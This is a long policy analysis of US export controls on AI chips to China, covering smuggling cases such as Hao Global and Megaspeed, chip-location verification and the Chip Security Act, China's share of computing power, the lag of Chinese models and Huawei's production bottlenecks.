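Prosecutors have proved only a small part of this in court. In December 2025, the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced that Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling, and that the government had seized over $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI's list of cases attributes to Hao Global 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China. Two other businessmen in the investigation were in custody but had not been convicted.

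The Supermicro case is far larger, but so far there are only charges. Prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. They specifically allege in the indictment that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public.

The allegations against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business, have not led to public charges. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, but that Nvidia had counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. Epoch AI treats the gap of 50,000 as possible diversion but accepts that none of those chips may have gone to China.

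*Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* reports that Singapore has been running its own inquiry since February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases.

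Megaspeed denies any violation. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes its statement that reviews by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has also said it investigated and debunked the allegations. As of 1 December 2026 there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

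On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Licence applications face a presumption of denial. In the rule, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

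*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay in listing Megaspeed, while President Trump said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been careful not to upset China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing covers chips made abroad, because it omits a footnote that BIS often uses to cover them. BIS replied that its existing rules already do so. The listing came hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned that month over a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive.

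The best-known foundry case involves TSMC-made dies that were discovered in Huawei's AI processor in October 2024. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025)). The dies show that Huawei obtained chips made by TSMC, but the listing is an administrative decision, not a court finding about who arranged it. Officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, enough for a million of Huawei's two-die processors. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes no foundry orders, so its total probably omits these dies.

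### BIS's resources and the checks it relies on

BIS had roughly 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025. Nvidia's data centre business, at its latest quarterly rate, takes in that much about every four hours. Congress has since increased the agency's funding. Only some of its staff work on chips, because it handles export controls on everything from machine tools to gun silencers.

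The government has nevertheless brought large cases. It has charged 17 defendants in six investigations since the start of the current Trump administration, according to the joint statement. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to China, the second-highest penalty the Bureau of Industry and Security had ever imposed (*Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2026). A large company with American assets has much to lose from such a penalty, but a front company can close, so penalties have to threaten the people behind it.

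Seizing shipments may not be enough to stop smuggling, because smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. A smuggler who buys servers for $100 million and can resell them for $150 million breaks even when the government seizes one shipment in three. At a resale price of $200 million, the smuggler breaks even when it seizes one in two. Below those rates, smuggling is still profitable on average, before other costs, unless smugglers also face a serious risk of prison or large fines. Detecting a sale months later can lead to prosecution but doesn't recover the chips.

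Because BIS can't inspect most shipments, the law makes sellers do much of the checking. An exporter has to check the destination, the end use and whether the buyer is on the Entity List. It can't avoid responsibility by ignoring warning signs, because the rules treat being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it. According to Johnson, the November 2026 rule also requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate whether people in embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer.

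Preventing smuggling is harder for Nvidia than for a company that sells directly to users, because many of its chips pass through server makers and distributors. Nvidia can refuse to supply a suspicious company and ask its partners to do the same, and it sometimes inspects sites. But an inspection may have a commercial purpose. Epoch AI cites a broker's account of a $120 million order that required a visit from Nvidia to check that the equipment was properly installed. The order was for a Chinese appliance company, and Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips in the order as smuggled.

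Checks by other governments can help, particularly where chips change hands. Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also recommends know-your-customer checks, partly because the US government can't otherwise tell how companies get around its rules.

### Measuring a chip's location by signal delay

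A chip can provide evidence of its own location by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ c × t ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and t is the time between the message and the reply. The formula divides by two because the signal has to travel there and back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds (ms), the chip is at most 1,500 km away.

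In practice the chip will be closer than that, because light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip and network equipment add delays. A chip 1,500 km away would take at least 15 ms to respond over fibre. A cautious verifier still uses the speed of light in a vacuum, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

Suppose an exporter says that its chips are in southern Malaysia, and a trusted server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so a chip there would need at least 13 ms to answer, and a reply within 10 ms rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Checking that a chip is in northern Vietnam is harder. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1 ms to rule out China, which is difficult on an ordinary network.

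Someone hiding a chip's location can delay its replies to a server but can't make them arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, as long as the chip's key has not been copied. A slow reply proves little, since the chip may just have a poor connection. Using several servers can narrow down the area, but only if the chip answers each of them quickly enough.

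The method doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would pass the test, so enforcing the separate limits on rented compute requires other checks. A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond. If 1% of 100,000 exported chips were offline for repairs in a given week, 1,000 would fail to respond even if none had been smuggled. Investigators would need to wait, ask for an explanation and then visit the sites where many chips still weren't responding.

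### What Nvidia has built and what Congress has proposed

Nvidia's H100 and later data centre chips already contain a secret key that lets a customer check whether a chip is genuine, so the signing step need not require new hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Customers choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence, so a company planning to divert chips could leave it out.

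Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make chip security mechanisms a condition of export. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the House bill now includes the Act along with two other bills on chip exports. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed such measures five days earlier (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

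*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June version of the Act, would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible mechanisms and a year to issue a final rule. If the Act became law this December on those terms, the rule would be due in December 2027. Exported chips would then need a mechanism for reliably verifying whether they had been diverted to a destination of concern.

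The department could accept methods other than signal delay, such as periodic site inspections or statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips. It could require exporters to report failed checks and signs of tampering, and keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip. The June text does not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It also exempts chips inside the United States, even though people have smuggled chips out of the country.

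Inspections can work with small samples if the inspector picks chips at random from Nvidia's sales list for a customer. The owner would have to produce those particular chips, identified by serial number. If 5% of the chips on the list were missing, an inspector who asked to see 60 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 37% were missing, the size of the alleged Megaspeed gap, asking to see ten would give a 99% chance.

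Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version called for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner with enough warning could prepare for the visit. Rehman also argues that the deadlines are too long, but they are upper limits, and the department could write stricter rules sooner.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version of the bill approved in committee would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is little compared with even one large smuggling case, but it excludes costs to chipmakers and their customers.

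### Security, privacy and customer trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement the measures, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

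Even a feasible location check could create a security risk, because any software that communicates with an outside server could contain a flaw that attackers exploit. The same flaw might affect millions of chips. A mechanism that only signs a random number carries less risk than one that can switch the chip off, because it doesn't give the server control over the chip. This is a good reason to keep location checks separate from remote control, as the June text allows.

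A database of every exported chip's location would also be sensitive, because it would show competitors or foreign spies where companies and governments have their computing power. Checking location by signal delay can reveal less, since the verifier may need to know only that a chip is within several hundred kilometres of a server. Under the June text, the department must prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms, but a central record of locations and users would still attract attackers.

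Foreign customers may not believe that a tracking feature does only what its maker claims. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Customers in friendly countries could also worry about depending on the United States. Publishing the feature's design and letting outside experts test it would help, and letting customers choose between verification servers in different countries might too.

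Lost sales are a smaller risk while AI chips are scarce and most alternatives also come from American companies. The risk would grow if Huawei or another foreign company could offer comparable chips in large numbers without tracking. The June text allows the department to waive the requirements for this reason, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

### Which hardware measures are ready

Location checks give the government little information about how a chip is used. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict the use of AI hardware and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The table lists several, starting with the most mature. Some rely on data from outside the chip.

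| Measure | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage reports from cloud billing records | Deployable now | They omit privately owned chips and use spread across providers |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection | It can't tell AI from other heavy computing on its own |
| Software that recognises AI training | Deployable now with a cooperative operator | Nobody has systematically tested it against disguise |
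| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide work among providers |
| Meters on the chip that count operations | Requires research and development | No working prototype that resists tampering |
| Licences and limits enforced by the chip | Among the least mature | The owner has physical access and a reason to defeat them |

Usage reports are the most practical starting point, because cloud companies already collect most of the data to bill customers and detect fraud. The data would be much less reliable if it came from an owner who wanted to deceive the government. The H100 has counters that record its operations and data transfers, but they were built for debugging and software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against a determined opponent.

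A proposed licensing system would give each chip an allowance of computation, and once the chip had used it up, the owner would need a new authorisation to continue. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The difficult part is protecting the blocks from someone who has the chip in a laboratory.

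Another design puts the checks in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure. This is easier to protect, but all traffic to and from the AI chip would pass through that processor, and nobody has yet published how much this would slow the chip down. The processor would also be a single point of failure.

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is a more realistic goal than a chip that nobody can break into. A seal or enclosure only has to show inspectors that someone opened it. Nuclear inspectors already use seals this way, but a sealed enclosure for an AI chip running at full speed still needs development. Tamper evidence also requires someone to inspect the chip, so it is of little use for hardware that has disappeared.

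Satellites can help find some missing hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* cites evidence that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. It also notes that Epoch AI had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, but had located only 15% of the total in particular facilities. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government could find more. Even so, recording a chip's location from the day of sale is much easier than searching for it later.

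### Signs that enforcement is failing

The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how well enforcement works, because it rises both when investigators get better at finding smugglers and when there is more smuggling. The price of smuggled servers in China is more informative. If they cost twice the normal price, buyers are paying a large premium for risk and scarcity. A fall in that premium while the rules and demand stayed the same would suggest that smuggling had become easier. But the premium can also fall because legal chips become available, so analysts have to compare it with the rules and legal sales at the time.

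Physical counts are even better. A growing gap between the chips a company has bought and those it can show to inspectors is a warning, even if trade figures look normal. Orders for more chips than a buyer's data centres can power are also a warning. At 2 kilowatts each, 50,000 chips need 100 megawatts. A buyer with only 20 megawatts can run 10,000 of them and should be able to explain where the other 40,000 will go.

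The speed of the response matters as much as the number of warnings. If a chipmaker stops selling to a company over suspected diversion, other sellers may keep supplying the company during the year or more the government takes to restrict it publicly. Repeated purchases by organisations already on the Entity List would be a worse sign, because the government has identified those buyers and they are still getting the chips.

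## Judging what the controls have done to Chinese AI

Judging the export controls means comparing Chinese AI today with what it would have been without them. A strong Chinese model doesn't prove that the controls failed, because it might have appeared sooner without them. A chip shortage in China doesn't prove that they worked either, because Chinese AI companies also have less money to buy chips. The six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, Brookings notes, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The controls may explain part of this difference, since a company short of chips can't serve as many paying customers.

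Whether the controls have worked also depends on their goal. That goal could be to keep advanced chips from China's military, to keep American models ahead, to limit China's total computing power, or to keep China dependent on foreign chips. These goals can conflict, because a ban that reduces China's computing power also gives it a reason to make its own chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year but argued that the United States would keep an important advantage because it owned far more chips.

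There is little public evidence on whether the controls have met their military goal. Some restricted chips have reached universities on US blacklists, but a military model may need so few chips that they would not be noticeable in national totals. The other goals are easier to measure.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Its data on chip ownership put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that share had fallen over time. The 5% figure covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought.

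ChinaTalk also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or roughly an eighth of the world total.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
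| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate is based on how many chips Chinese AI companies would need for the work they do, such as training models and answering users. It also comes to about 2.8 million, although its author calls the method less precise and accepts that both estimates could be wrong.

H100-equivalents understate what China can do with some of these chips. Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents but match about 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth. China is therefore better supplied for running models than for training them.

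A rough calculation shows how far the controls may have set China back. China once provided up to 25% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, Tom's Hardware reports. If Chinese buyers had obtained a quarter of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, they would have had 5 million instead of 2.8 million. At the growth rates used earlier for a chip shortage, that difference amounts to about three and a half months of progress if algorithms improve regardless of chip supply, and nearly eight months if improving them depends on experiments that need chips. A quarter is probably too high, because American companies have since raised their spending much faster than Chinese ones. But the controls also left more chips for American buyers during a shortage, which widened the gap between the two countries further.

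### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of China's lag range from almost nothing to a year and a half. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percentage points apart, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023, according to the website *US vs China*. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Stanford's researchers as saying that China has "nearly erased any U.S. lead". Brookings puts the lag at several months or more. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months.

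These figures measure different things. The Stanford comparison uses a leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers, and two models can both answer everyday questions well even if one is far better at difficult work. Brookings finds that American models still clearly lead in mathematics, programming and long tasks done without human help. Converting a test score into a lag in months is also hard, because the lag depends on how fast the leaders were improving when they passed that score.

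The gap in chatbot quality nevertheless narrowed while the United States was tightening its controls, which is the best evidence that the controls failed to keep American models far ahead. It is weaker evidence about what strict controls would do. Until late 2023, Nvidia could sell China the H800, which had about 80% of the H100's training speed. Chinese companies could stockpile foreign memory until the end of 2024, and they could rent any chip abroad until November 2026.

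### What efficient models prove

Chinese developers have done a lot with limited hardware. Their models typically use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each token. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion of them for each token. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that its main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold in the American executive order of 2023. He had to assume the amount of training text, because Moonshot hasn't published it.

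The China specialist Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that limited computing power had pushed Chinese companies towards more efficient designs. He attributed the limits to export controls, weaker domestic chips and a lack of capital. American companies also have good reasons to save computing power, so Chinese engineers would probably have worked on efficiency without the controls, but less hard.

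DeepSeek's results look less surprising once its lag behind American companies is taken into account. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had achieved results comparable to theirs with about a twentieth of their computing power. At the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI had a quarter of its current computing power 12 months ago and an eighth 18 months ago. DeepSeek therefore has about a fifth of what a leading lab had at the same stage if it is 12 months behind, and two fifths if it is 18 months behind. With algorithms improving threefold a year, matching an earlier result takes about a third of the original computing power after 12 months and a fifth after 18. Ordinary progress in algorithms would then explain most of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency if the lag is 12 months, and all of it if the lag is 18 months.

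Some of the efficiency also comes from American models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, which saves much of the work of learning how to produce good answers. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, although analysts say it isn't the only explanation for their progress. A company that relies on distillation can follow at low cost, but only after someone else has trained the better model.

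Comparisons based on a model's final training run also leave out most of the computing power used to develop it. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the total. The rest goes into experiments, smaller trial models and later training.

Efficient Chinese models show that controls of this strength can't stop a capable country from building good models some months later. This doesn't mean chips have stopped mattering, since a company with more chips can use the same efficient methods on a larger scale.

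### What DeepSeek and Moonshot report

According to minutes quoted by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang himself said that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources" and that differences in talent, models and applications all resulted from differences in computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, most of them delivered in the previous two months.

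Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. But Cunningham notes a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated that a confidential discussion had leaked. This suggests that at least some of the material is real. Liang was also speaking to investors, and he may have wanted to persuade them that their money would close the gap.

One of his claims looks too pessimistic. He reportedly said that the largest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all of its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing power. Training such a model on 35 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Twenty thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would finish the final training run in four months. If that run is a fifth of the total work, the whole project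 might take 20 months. That is very slow for this field, but possible. Developers would probably train the model on more text, which would take longer.

The strongest report of harm from the controls concerns rented chips. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

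This forecast gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot depends on foreign data centres. If every release takes a fixed amount of computation, the interval between releases doubles when Moonshot loses half of its computing power. In Greenblatt's equation, where researchers can partly make up for missing chips, doubling the interval takes a loss of 79%. In ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country, rented chips make up only 36% of computing power, so Moonshot appears to depend on them more than most Chinese companies do.

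How far longer intervals between releases would set Moonshot back depends on how much each release improves on the last. If each improved by twice as much as before, Moonshot's newest model would only be three months older on average. If each brought the usual improvement, Moonshot would progress at half speed and fall another six months behind each year. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

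Z.AI, another Chinese developer, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. One of the people quoted by The Business Times attributed the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation, so chips may not be Z.AI's main problem so far. The new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that it says matches models three or four times its size.

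### Rented chips abroad

The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing power is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. There is plenty of computing power to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were commercially available, and ChinaTalk's estimate for China would be about a ninth of that.

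The time signals take to travel between China and the data centre is probably not a serious obstacle to large training runs on these chips, although ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can do such runs for this reason. During training, chips exchange data mainly with other chips at the same site, so a delay between the engineers and the site hardly matters. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad could cause more trouble, as could having to divide a run among several small sites.

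ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would lose about 36% of their computing power if they lost all their rented chips. By the same method as before, that would delay them by just under three months if algorithms improved regardless of computing power, or just under six if improving algorithms depended on experiments. The November 2026 rule does not cut off all rented chips, because a data centre can still rent a few hundred advanced chips to Chinese companies without a licence.

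It is too early to measure the rule's effect, but there are signs it has changed the market. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 also fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. Lower Chinese demand could explain the drop, but so could new supply.

### What limits Chinese chip production

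Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's chips would provide the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's that of 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

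The mix of chips in this estimate shows which component Huawei lacks. The table's last column converts chip counts to H100-equivalents, at about 0.5 for each Ascend 950 and 0.77 for each older 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Units, 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
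| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Both versions of the 950 use the same logic die, so Huawei has enough dies for at least 1.07 million chips. It has enough suitable HBM for only 320,000, and Chinese factories make only three quarters of that memory. Because HBM is the smallest term in the formula for chip output, more logic dies would let Huawei make more chips with slow memory, but not more of the 950DT.

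Huawei got around part of the shortage by giving the 950PR a cheaper kind of memory, probably similar to what phones use. This memory moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The lower speed hurts performance when a model writes its answer, but relatively little when it reads a long prompt, because the chip then does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it loads.

This workaround explains why an earlier forecast was too low. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) predicted that the HBM shortage would cut production from 805,000 chips in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 unless smuggling or Chinese memory makers filled the gap. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 chips with newly made or newly smuggled HBM. The forecast was right about memory, but Huawei found a use for chips without HBM and still had some old stock.

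The stock also shows how slowly the HBM controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 alone, just before the ban. Chinese firms had built up about 13 million in total, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight 16 GB stacks per chip, before allowing for packaging failures. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out only in 2026.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the main hope for replacing it. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used Chinese HBM alone, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The gap is the product of two ratios:

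Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte.

This is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200, for 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, for 2028. So as China makes more memory, Huawei's weak logic dies become a larger part of its problem. Huawei could put more dies beside each gigabyte of memory, but it would then need many more wafers from SMIC, China's leading foundry, and logic could become the bottleneck.

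### SMIC, EUV and stacked chips

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep about that twofold lead through 2030.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Huawei's designs suggest they are a problem. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm², and the newer 950 has two of about 400 mm², which makes the new chip slower than the old one at some calculations. In one illustration, Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70% for a phone chip of 137 mm². The yield formula then gives 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate the larger AI die would yield 18% and the smaller one 35%. A wafer would provide about 13 good dies of the larger size or 48 of the smaller, so the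 smaller dies would give more than twice as much working silicon. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the smaller die would yield 67%.

China is trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip with it. Epoch AI thinks Chinese efforts to build advanced lithography machines are unlikely to succeed before 2030.

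Until then, Huawei hopes to add transistors by stacking one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei started with a phone chip in 2026 and plans to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030. Small chips are much easier to stack. At the yields in Epoch AI's illustration, half of all pairs of phone dies would be free of defects, compared with only about 1% of pairs of 800 mm² dies. Most of the machines for bonding the layers aren't under export controls. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China at the end of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic dies in 2028, on a much finer process.

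Huawei is more competitive in large systems. It already connects 384 chips so that they work almost as one machine, and plans to connect 8,192. This takes a lot of space, power and money. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

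Chinese chips can still train large models. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. LongCat 2.0 is about as good as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Cunningham also estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs and, in theory, five days on 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s.

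### Did the controls backfire?

Critics, including Nvidia, argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Nvidia says it had 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. By 2025 its share had fallen to 55%, and Chinese companies had 41%, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) reports that Bernstein expects Nvidia's share to fall to about 8% and Huawei's to rise to about half. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

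On this view, the experience Huawei gains matters more than the money. Nvidia's CUDA software improved over many years partly because demanding customers found its faults. If Chinese AI developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will find the faults in Huawei's software instead, and Huawei can use what it learns to design better chips. Since many Chinese companies publish their models, users elsewhere could then adopt both the models and the chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. If China stopped buying American chips, the United States would lose the sales and could no longer use the threat of withholding chips as leverage.

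Supporters reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway, and that the controls made this slower and more expensive. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers, so American sales would take little business from it, and that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese chips in any case. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues that China already wants to catch up, and that selling it chips or chipmaking equipment would help it do so.

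Time is especially valuable to supporters of the controls who expect AI to advance quickly. Anthropic argues that tighter controls now could help democracies gain a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it competes with Chinese companies, as does Nvidia because it could sell chips to them.

Much of Nvidia's later decline in China was Beijing's choice, which gives some support to those who favour the controls. The United States decided in July 2025 to allow H20 sales again, which should have helped Nvidia recover, but Chinese officials told companies to stop ordering its chips after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting China addicted to American technology. Nvidia had American licences for the H200 by March 2026 and restarted production, but China took months to allow orders and then allowed them only for certain institutions and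 uses.

The American controls also contributed to China's turn away from Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, but the American licence requirement was in force for most of that time. Before 2022, Chinese companies bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia despite China's policy of self-sufficiency. The controls gave Beijing a practical reason to enforce that policy and Chinese companies a reason to go along with it. Nobody can say how much of Beijing's present attitude would exist without the controls.

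Huawei's production fits the supporters' case better than the critics', because the company has enough customers but not enough HBM. The extra demand can still attract investment in memory. Cunningham's co-authors at the newsletter Tech Buzz China report that CXMT's shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in 2026 and that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. But CXMT mostly makes ordinary memory, which has become scarce everywhere, so it would probably have attracted investors even without the controls.

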